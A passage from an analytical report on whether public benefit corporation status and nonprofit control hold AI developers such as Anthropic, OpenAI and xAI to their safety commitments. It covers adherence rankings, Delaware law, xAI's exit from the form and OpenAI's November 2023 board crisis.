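| White House, July 2023 signatories | 7 | 1st, 2nd | 1 in 21 (4.8%) |
| The same, counting Inflection | 7 | 1st, 2nd, 7th | 11 in 35 (31%) |
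| White House, all signatories | 16 | 1st, 2nd | 1 in 120 (0.8%) |
| Safety index, winter 2025 | 8 | 1st, 2nd | 1 in 28 (3.6%) |
| Safety index, summer 2026 | 9 | 1st, 2nd | 1 in 36 (2.8%) |
| The same, counting xAI | 9 | 1st, 2nd, 7th | 11 in 84 (13%) |
| The same, American-owned companies only | 5 | 1st, 2nd | 1 in 10 (10%) |
| Seoul frameworks put into practice | 7 | Tied 1st, tied 3rd | 7 in 21 (33%) |
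| Transparency index, 2025 | 6 | 5th, and 2nd at best | At least 9 in 15 (60%) |

The 1 in 120 figure is the most impressive but the least informative. It comes from including companies such as Adobe, Palantir and Apple, which don't compete to build the most capable general-purpose models and had less reason to organise themselves around the commitments. Adding these low-scoring companies makes the top two places look less like luck but provides no evidence about the effect of legal structure. Wang and colleagues found that the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association. Among those six, OpenAI and Anthropic would take the top two places by chance 1 time in 15 (6.7%).

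The same thing happens in the safety index. Four of its nine companies are Chinese or French and had published no framework. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) acknowledged that it scored companies on norms, such as self-governance and sharing information, that are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Excluding those four companies raises the chance from 2.8% to 10%.

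Multiplying the small percentages together would also be a mistake, because the rankings cover mostly the same companies and draw on the same public documents. Agreement between two of them is much weaker evidence than agreement between two separate experiments would be. The percentages also make the theory look stronger because they count only results that favour public-interest structures. Allowing for an effect in either direction would double the 4.8% to 9.5%. With two companies among seven, 4.8% is the strongest result this test could give, however large the true effect.

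Even a convincing result wouldn't show that structure was the cause, because OpenAI and Anthropic differ from Google and Meta in more than legal form. Most obviously, AI is OpenAI's and Anthropic's whole business.

### How scoring decisions change the ranking

The gaps at the top of the White House ranking are one point each, and Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 company-indicator pairs, or 75.6%. The researchers call this agreement substantial, but I wouldn't call it high, because two people awarding points at random, at the 53% rate in the final scores, would agree about half the time. The top four companies could plausibly have finished in a different order.

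On two of the indicators, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned points. One was for sharing information with the government, which both did by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models, and the other was for testing models against every type of risk the White House had named. The ranking depends completely on these two indicators. Without them, OpenAI and Google would tie on 23 points and Anthropic and Microsoft on 22, and the chance of a result at least this good would rise from 4.8% to 24%. There is still a good case for keeping them, because they are arguably two of the most important safety indicators on the list.

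Other scoring choices matter less. One of the eight commitments was to help address society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change, which has little to do with making AI safe. Anthropic scored zero on it, and removing it would put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 24 points to 23, though both would still be in the top two. Removing the four watermarking indicators, which many companies satisfied only because they made no audio or image models, would not change how the seven July 2023 signatories compare, since all of them received full marks.

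The paper also gives two different average scores for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The difference matches the effect of changing Palantir's score from zero to 100%, and the paper gives Palantir both scores in different places. One company can therefore move the average by about six points, though this inconsistency doesn't affect the companies that matter most here.

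### Raters who reward disclosure

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so a zero does not show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Google, for example, received no point for protecting its model weights from cyberattacks, although it is hard to believe that Google leaves them unprotected. A company may have good reason not to describe its defences in public.

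The scores can also overstate adherence, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. This kind of scoring can show that a company did something relevant, but it rarely reveals a breach.

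If OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about safety than Google or Meta, a method based on public documents will overstate how much better they keep their promises. Their structures might lead them to publish more, but that would be a different effect from keeping promises better. OpenAI's low score on the transparency index is some evidence against this explanation. However, the index covers subjects such as training data, which companies often keep secret for commercial reasons, so a company can score badly and still be open about safety tests.

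The scores may also depend on who supplies the evidence. For the 2025 transparency index, OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote reports on their own models, while the researchers prepared the reports for Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports may have had a better chance of earning points, because they know where their documentation is and can add to it.

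The Future of Life Institute also sends companies a survey and counts whether they answer as one of its 37 indicators. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered in 2026. xAI skipped it for the first time, which probably lowered its score. That wasn't the main reason for its F, since the reviewers also cited large gaps in its testing and reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children.

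### Companies that promise more have more to break

A developer that makes 40 checkable promises and breaks four has kept 90% of them, the same share as a developer that makes ten and breaks one. Counting only breaches would make the developer that promised more look four times worse. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so a count of Seoul breaches would leave them out.

Rankings that reward ambition have the opposite bias. In the safety index, reviewers gave Z.ai and Mistral some credit for having signed safety commitments even though neither had published a framework, and one reviewer dismissed such pledges as "generic". A company can improve its standing as soon as it signs, before anyone can tell whether it will keep its commitments.

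Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by scoring every company on the same promises, but promises broad enough for sixteen companies to sign tend to be vague and fairly easy to keep. For example, one of the 30 indicators is whether a company published a list of a model's abilities, and all sixteen did, including Apple. None of the indicators measures whether a company delayed a profitable model because its safeguards weren't ready, which is the kind of decision a trust or a nonprofit parent is supposed to influence.

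The companies that make themselves easiest to check may end up with the worst-looking records. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists all its voluntary commitments beside what it has done to meet them. A journalist looking for a broken promise can start with that page. Many of Anthropic's competitors have no such list, so the journalist would first have to work out what they had promised.

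## Does public benefit corporation status bind a company to its safety commitments?

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) in Delaware, and xAI had a similar status in Nevada until May 2024. PBC status could bind a company to its promises by giving directors duties that rule out breaking those promises, or by giving someone the right to sue the directors. Delaware's law does a little of each but mostly protects directors' freedom to decide.

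### What the Delaware statute requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires these companies to name at least one specific public benefit in their charters. The benefit can be almost any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than the shareholders. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". OpenAI Group's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Neither purpose mentions testing, safeguards or a safety framework, so either company could break a safety commitment and still claim to be pursuing its purpose.

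Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its stated public benefit with the interests of shareholders and of the people the company materially affects. The statute does not weight or rank these interests. If finishing a safety test would delay a model by a month and cost $2 billion in sales, the board could delay the model or release it, and in either case say that it had balanced all three.

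The law also treats directors who make such decisions as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director interested, so a director whose shares would rise in value if a model were released could still vote on the release with this protection.

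Under the statute, a PBC's directors owe no duty to people based on their interest in the public benefit or on how the company's conduct affects them. Humanity is the intended beneficiary at both Anthropic and OpenAI Group, but no one can sue their directors on that basis.

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement of its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about its results and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the standards. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or, as CNA points out, hire an independent auditor. If the board's standards don't cover the company's safety framework, the statement could leave out a breach of the framework.

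A company once needed two-thirds of the votes to give up PBC status. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), which outlines the statute at the time, lists a section on the votes required for certain charter amendments and mergers. Delaware removed the two-thirds requirement in 2020, and the same section of the current Delaware Code only bars mergers with certain nonprofits. A company can now leave the form with an ordinary charter amendment, which takes the board's approval and a majority of the voting power. Because of this freedom to leave, law professors Fisch and Solomon question what value the form has, especially in a listed company.

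A founder with most of the votes could end a company's PBC status with the board's agreement, unless the charter required more. A listed company would at least have to tell its shareholders about the change.

### Who can sue

Shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance only if, on the day they sue, they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, owning $2 million worth is also enough.

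At a company of Anthropic's size, the second threshold is far lower than the first. Before the listing, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) gave the company's expected value as $1.5 trillion. Two percent of that is $30 billion, 15,000 times the $2 million that a listed company's shareholders need. At the offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Before the listing, a lawsuit would have needed investors on the scale of Amazon or Google, which sell competing AI models. Now a small fund could bring one, or a group of employees who pooled their shares.

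OpenAI Group isn't publicly listed, so its shareholders still need a 2% stake to sue. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than that, but the Foundation already appoints the directors and would have little reason to sue them.

Shareholders who meet the threshold must also satisfy Delaware's other rules for lawsuits on a company's behalf, including one that normally requires plaintiffs to have owned shares when the conduct took place. Under that rule, a campaigner who bought $2 million of Anthropic stock after a reckless release couldn't use it to challenge that release. Someone harmed by a model, such as the victim of a cyberattack, would have to rely on other areas of law.

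### The first court ruling on PBC directors

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but its courts did not rule directly on PBC directors' duties until July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. In January 2025 it urgently needed cash to satisfy the terms of its existing loans. Two lenders that already owned 25.5% of its stock offered $20 million in a deal that would also turn nearly $109 million of debt into shares and give them almost 85% of the company. The deal priced the shares at $2.25, compared with $15.50 in MPower's previous funding round in 2021.

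A committee of three independent directors approved the deal in March 2025. Shareholders with more than half of the stock had asked for a vote but didn't get one. Holders of nearly 30% then sued, and Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed their claims in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026).

The ruling does show that PBC status changes directors' duties. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors must seek the best price for shareholders. Cook held that this can't be the sole aim of a PBC's directors, because the statute requires them to weigh other interests too. He left open whether courts should still review whether directors balanced those interests reasonably in a sale.

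The shareholders lost because the statute protects directors. They had conceded that the committee was independent, so they had to show that it was uninformed or that no sensible person would have approved the deal. They complained that the committee hadn't searched hard enough for a better offer. Cook replied that this concerned only the shareholders' financial interests, one of the three interests that PBC directors must inform themselves about. He read the last part of the test as a ban on waste, meaning a deal in which the company receives essentially nothing for what it gives up. MPower had received cash that it badly needed.

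An AI company's board might approve a release before the company has finished the tests its framework promises. If shareholders sued, they could hardly call the release a waste, because it would bring in revenue. Their lawsuit would probably fail if the directors had no conflict of interest and had read a staff report on the missing tests. It would have a better chance if the board had never asked about the risks. PBC status therefore gives directors some reason to request safety evidence before a release, but much less reason to act on it.

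Shareholders might also struggle to find out what the board knew. Cook faulted the MPower plaintiffs for not using their right to inspect company records, which could have shown whether the directors had balanced competing interests at all. An Anthropic shareholder might use the same right to seek board minutes about a skipped test.

The MPower dispute was about the shareholders' stakes, not the company's stated mission of access to education. No Delaware court appears to have ordered a PBC to honour its public purpose.

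### What a successful plaintiff could obtain

Directors are unlikely to owe damages. Delaware lets companies protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. For PBCs, the statute adds that a director's failure to balance competing interests doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. If a director did have to pay damages in a lawsuit on the company's behalf, the money would go to the company, not to the people its model had harmed.

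A court order would be more useful. If shareholders proved a breach, a judge could in principle block a decision or send it back to the board. However, the order wouldn't do much good unless it came before the model's release. The MPower plaintiffs asked the court to hurry, but it refused and ruled almost a year after they sued. They had waited more than four months after the deal to sue, so quicker plaintiffs might get a quicker hearing. But AI companies often announce a model on the day they release it, so shareholders may not know about a release in time to try to stop it.

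### What studies of PBCs have found

Most research on PBCs is about who invests in them and what their charters contain. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) studied all 295 Delaware PBCs that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. They found that these companies raised more than $2.5 billion in total, much of it from ordinary venture capital funds, but in slightly smaller rounds than other startups.

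PBCs that sold to consumers raised more money on average than other PBCs. This is consistent with companies using the form for publicity, which critics call purpose washing, but Dorff and colleagues also considered other explanations. They suspected that for-profit companies that adopted the form would still put profit ahead of their public purpose. They also predicted that investment in PBCs would mostly stay with small, new firms in the medium term, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been huge exceptions.

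In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024), Dammann compares the charters of all nineteen PBCs that had ever traded publicly, excluding shell companies created to buy other businesses, with those of similar ordinary companies. He argues that the statute's default rules commit a PBC only weakly to its purpose, so a company that wants a stronger commitment has to write it into its charter. Some of the nineteen had added several such provisions, others none, and most fell in between. Companies whose law firms had more relevant experience added more. Dammann concludes that lawmakers should hold off on stricter rules because companies and their lawyers are still learning how to use the form.

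The table shows how a charter could make PBC status more binding on an AI company.

| Subject | Statutory default | What a charter could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | At least one specific public benefit, in the company's own words | Named safety duties, such as testing before release |
| Progress report | To shareholders, at least every two years | A yearly public report with outside certification |
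| Failure to balance | Not bad faith, unless the director has a conflict of interest | Treatment as bad faith, so that directors could owe damages |
| Leaving the form | The ordinary vote for a charter amendment | A larger majority |

OpenAI Group's charter goes beyond the default by requiring its board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues. A company could go further and write its whole safety framework into its charter. Shareholders would then have to approve every revision, which would prevent the company from quietly weakening the framework but would also slow improvements.

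None of these studies measures whether PBCs keep more of their promises, expensive or cheap, than ordinary companies do.

### What happened when xAI left the form

xAI is the one leading AI developer that has given up the status, so it offers a rough before-and-after comparison. Musk set up the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. The article adds that Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's impact every year and the company to publish a report. On paper, this was stricter than Delaware's private statement every two years.

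xAI dropped the status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI, according to Nevada records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It made no public announcement. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, later found the filings that CNBC reported on. A summary of that report on Dailymotion relays experts' observation that xAI never published the impact reports expected of such a company. It also notes that Musk's lawyer was still describing xAI as a PBC in court filings in May 2025, a year after the change.

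The xAI safety commitments that outsiders can check came later. The company signed the Seoul commitments in the same month it gave up its public benefit corporation status. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework that covered only future models. It promised a final version within three months but missed that deadline. In July it released Grok 4 without the usual report on safety tests, and in August it published that report and the final framework.

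xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025 and did not become a public benefit corporation again. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026 to launch data centres into space, according to Berg's *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (2026). At the time, SpaceX was planning a stock market listing, which followed in June at a value of more than $1 trillion. xAI also needed money. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a company with billions of dollars of debt, little revenue and growing trouble with regulators over sexualised images from its chatbot.

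xAI's publications did not dwindle after it stopped being a benefit corporation, as they should have if that status had made it more open about safety. It published neither a safety framework nor an impact report as a benefit corporation, and it published a framework, late, as an ordinary company, most likely because the Seoul commitments called for one. One sign of a decline came after the SpaceX deal, when xAI skipped the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time, but by then it had been an ordinary company for about two years.

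xAI's case is weak evidence about public benefit corporations in general. The company had the status for only about a year, when it was young and had made few safety promises. Musk controlled it before and after the change, so the comparison can't show how the status would work under directors independent of a founder. The case does show that a private company can drop the status without the public noticing.

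### Permission to put safety first

Defenders of the form value it mainly for what it allows directors to do. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that boards that take their balancing duties seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profits. The law protects directors who decide that safety is worth the cost. Anthropic warned investors in its listing documents that its board may not resolve conflicts in the shareholders' favour.

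The protection matters most when someone offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform, but he offered so much money that, in Gadinis's view, refusing would have breached their duties to shareholders. The MPower ruling made it clearer that a PBC's directors can turn down the highest bid. An AI company's board could use that freedom to refuse a buyer who planned to scrap its safety tests.

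Public benefit corporation status makes less difference to decisions about releasing models, because an ordinary corporation's board can also hold one back. OpenAI Group scrapped the release of its latest model in September 2026 over security concerns. Its charter plainly allowed this expensive decision, but a company doesn't need a special charter to make it.

Critics reply that a company that is free to favour safety is also free to favour profit, and that the purposes in the charters are too vague to tell a good balance from a bad one. Outsiders could at least roughly check the purposes of some PBCs. The eyewear company Warby Parker promises to provide access to products and services that promote vision, and the insurer Lemonade makes charitable giving a core feature of its insurance, so outsiders could count the glasses and the donations. No comparable measure exists for the long-term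 benefit of humanity, and experts told Ortutay that Anthropic's structure gives the company wide leeway in deciding how to measure it.

A promise still binds a company more firmly in a charter than in a prospectus. When Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, it told investors about its motto, "Don't Be Evil", but Ortutay notes that the motto had no legal force. Anthropic's purpose is part of its charter, so its directors can't ignore it, but they can interpret it. One board could read "responsibly develop" as a reason to hold back a model until every promised test is complete, while another could decide that the words allow an early release. Shareholders would have little hope of proving in court that the second board had misread the clause.

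## Did nonprofit control hold OpenAI to its commitments before 2025?

Before its October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's mission had stronger formal protection than public benefit corporation (PBC) status gives, because from 2019 its investors agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days.

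### The Charter

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In official filings in 2016 and 2017, OpenAI described its aim as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Fortune, 2026).

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its boldest promise was that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also committed to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to minimise conflicts of interest among its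 staff and backers.

It would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken any of these commitments. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is "value-aligned" and how close that rival is to AGI, and it has never announced that a rival qualified. The Charter also describes a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. A fiduciary duty is normally a duty of loyalty that someone can enforce in court, but the Charter gave nobody a right to sue.

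OpenAI's promise of openness was vaguer. In 2018 it was publishing most of its research, and it predicted in the Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce this. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and design, citing competition as well as safety. The Charter hadn't listed competition as a reason to publish less, but OpenAI had only made a prediction about publishing, so withholding these details departed at most from the Charter's spirit.

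OpenAI revised its other statements more than it broke them. Its filing for 2024, when the nonprofit was still in charge, cut the mission to one sentence that no longer mentioned safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise to stop competing, according to index.vn.

### The capped-profit company

By 2019 OpenAI had decided it needed billions of dollars for computing power, which donations were unlikely to supply. That March it created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in before the nonprofit's share began.

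OpenAI (2019) said in *OpenAI LP* that investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. The company's operating agreement, as quoted by the campaign Not For Private Gain, gave the mission and the Charter precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit".

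OpenAI's nonprofit board could lawfully delay a model, put all the revenue into research, pay investors nothing or dismiss the chief executive. Unlike the directors of a public benefit corporation, its directors could put the mission first without balancing it against investors' financial interests. This protection was weaker in practice, partly because the chief executive sat on the board.

The cap on investors' returns also loosened while the nonprofit was in control, shrinking the nonprofit's claim on any windfall. In 2019 OpenAI expected the cap to be lower for later investors, but in 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would raise it by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in about four years.

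### What the directors heard about releases

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety committee that reviewed new uses of GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the committee had approved three contentious enhancements. Helen Toner, then a board member, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

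*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a similar incident. Mira Murati testified in 2026 that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman falsely told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Her testimony suggests that the review process depended on what the chief executive told people, though it doesn't prove that the model escaped review.

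The directors were sometimes uninformed about OpenAI's products. Toner said in 2024 that they learned about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview based on a family of models that was already available, so the release may not have seemed important enough to tell the board about. The board's apparent unfamiliarity with GPT-4 is harder to excuse. The writer Gwern summarises an outside tester's account as showing that the board hadn't tried the model and was unaware of ways around its safeguards.

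These were failures to follow internal rules or inform the board, and they mostly predate OpenAI's main public safety commitments, which began with the White House pledges of July 2023, so they weren't strictly breaches of a safety commitment. But the board was supposed to be the safeguard, and it often learned about releases only after others had.

### Five days in November 2023

Two executives brought allegations about Altman to the board in October 2023, according to Zeff (2024) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*. The board then had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question site Quora. Sutskever, also OpenAI's chief scientist, assembled about seventy pages of internal messages as evidence against Altman and Brockman. He was so afraid of Altman that he sent the pages to other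 directors as disappearing messages, according to the New Yorker investigation discussed by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*.

**Thursday 16 November.** The four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman in a video meeting at noon that he was being fired. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president, and he resigned that evening, according to Fortune (2023).

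On Saturday 18 November, a senior executive told staff that the board had not fired Altman for malfeasance. Investors and employees pressed for his return, and Altman organised his response from his San Francisco home, which he called a "sort of government-in-exile".

On Sunday 19 November, Altman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate. Murati was by then trying to bring him back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

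On Monday 20 November, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. OpenAI employees began signing a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Sutskever also signed and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

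Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, became a director. D'Angelo was the only existing director to stay, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

Altman did not regain his board seat at first, and he accepted an outside investigation. Brockman was not on the initial new board either. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation ended.

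### The reasons for the dismissal

The directors never published a list of reasons. Shear wrote that they had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety", as *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* reports. Later accounts suggest that the crisis may still have been connected to safety commitments. Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, according to *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024). Sutskever also accused Altman in his memos of deceiving people about safety protocols, according to Blaze Media's *Sam Altman described as 'sociopath' by board member in brutal insider report* (2026).

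The two accounts are compatible. The directors could have dismissed Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, including about safety reviews. Toner gave that explanation to the Swiss broadcaster SRF in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, saying that the board wasn't getting the information it needed and couldn't do its job without trusting the chief executive.

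The departing directors had insisted on the investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale conducted. In its March 2024 summary, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. It said the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

Outsiders can't check that summary. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow, who co-wrote the New Yorker investigation, says the firm delivered its findings orally and the only public document was a press release of about 800 words. He contrasts this with the hundreds of pages the firm published on Enron and WorldCom. OpenAI also had an interest in ending the affair, so its summary is better evidence of what the new board wanted to announce than of what the old board knew.

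### Why the board lost

One explanation is that the structure failed because it left the directors dependent on Altman, whom they were supposed to supervise and who also had a vote on the board. In a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced, Gwern argued at the time that removing Toner, whom Altman had criticised over an academic paper, would have given Altman a temporary majority. Altman and Brockman would then have needed only one of the other three directors, and could have chosen new directors to make the majority permanent. Gwern thought this was why the board had failed to agree on new members.

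Toner and McCauley similarly argued in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI's experiment in governing itself had failed and that governments had to regulate AI companies, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). As former board members, they had an incentive to blame the structure instead of their own handling of it. But the board's legal power to remove the CEO did work. Four directors without a controlling stake removed Sam Altman in a single call, and no investor could veto the decision.

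Another explanation is that the board used its power badly. It gave employees one vague sentence of explanation, though it had seventy pages of evidence. It appointed Mira Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would support the decision, and within three days it lost the support of OpenAI's chief scientist, who was himself a board member. Toner said in a deposition that Murati had been waiting to see how things would turn out, without realising that the outcome depended on her. Had Murati publicly backed the board on Friday, the staff might have reacted differently.

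Toner says the directors couldn't consult widely because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had learned of the plan. That explains why they kept the plan secret before the vote, but not why they stayed silent afterwards. They may have wanted to protect the executives who had complained, or feared a lawsuit, but the directors have never shown that these risks were greater than the risk of losing the whole company.

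A third explanation, close to Eldar and Ørberg's, is that formal power has little effect when staff and money can leave. About nine in ten employees threatened to go, and Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. In June 2026 Murati said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without Altman, although she had helped to bring him back and so had a reason to think his return was necessary.

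The directors could in principle have let that happen. An OpenAI lawyer warned Toner that the directors might breach their duties if the company collapsed, which she called an intimidation tactic, according to Fortune (2023). She had a good answer, because the nonprofit's duty was to its mission. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built the same kind of models at a company with no mission-first charter, and the nonprofit could have been left with almost nobody to oversee.

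The ability of staff and investors to leave best explains why Altman's dismissal was reversed, though the board's poor preparation probably hastened its defeat. A better explanation might have split the employees, but Microsoft could still have hired them. Separately, the structure had been failing to keep the board informed since at least a year earlier, when nobody was threatening to leave. Altman's return also weakened later directors' threat of removal.

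### Commitments under the new board

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, let the board reverse management's release decisions. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that employees had squeezed the framework's safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet its May launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners. It did run the tests, so this wasn't a clear breach, but the launch date seems to have determined how much time the testers had. There is no public sign that the directors knew about the rush or considered a delay.

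OpenAI also published GPT-4o's safety report late, in August, almost three months after it released the model. The White House commitments called for reports on significant new models but set no deadline, so OpenAI kept its promise, even though the report was no use to anyone deciding in May whether to rely on the model.

*Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers* (Burga, 2024) reports that in June 2024 current and former employees of the two companies signed a public letter saying that companies had information about the risks of advanced AI that they weren't obliged to share with the public. Most of the signatories came from OpenAI. Its nonprofit control hadn't prevented a complaint that employees also made about Google DeepMind, which is part of an ordinary listed company.

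OpenAI still scored highest on the White House commitments in Wang and colleagues' study. Together these records suggest that OpenAI mostly kept promises it could meet by publishing a document or running a programme. It did worse on promises that took time or computing power, such as its 2023 pledge to give a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team.

### Musk v. OpenAI

If the board didn't enforce the nonprofit's promises, that was left to outsiders, and Musk tried hardest. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018, and by the time he sued he ran a competitor, xAI. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August.

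By the trial, Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and, against Microsoft, aiding and abetting the breach. A claim for breach of charitable trust alleges that someone misused money given for a charitable purpose. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and then enriched themselves by turning it into a business.

Musk asked the court to remove both men, unwind the 2025 restructuring and order a payment. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that he sought more than $130 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm, while CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported $150 billion.

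Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the charitable trust claim go to a three-week trial in Oakland, despite doubts about whether a donor had standing to sue. Musk testified that he had been "a fool" who "gave them free funding to create a startup". The exhibits included Brockman's personal diaries and messages in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. The case also included Murati's testimony about the safety board.

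OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations came with no promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit arm. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI through a majority stake or merging it into Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Law professors Daniel Hemel and John Coates testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, which had created a great deal of value for the nonprofit. Their testimony doesn't show whether the company tested its models properly.

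On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. She said so much evidence supported the verdict that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Because Musk sued in August 2024, he could rely only on harm after August 2021 for the first claim and after August 2022 for the second. Musk argued that he hadn't understood how far OpenAI had changed until 2023, but the jury found that he knew about the conduct by 2021.

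The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors. The dismissal also shows how hard it can be to hold a charity to its mission when it changes in steps, as OpenAI did over several years, beginning with the capped-profit company in 2019. A donor who sues after the first step may have no harm to show yet, but by the time the harm is clear, it may be too late to sue.

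Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. xAI's appeal there concerns a different lawsuit, over trade secrets.

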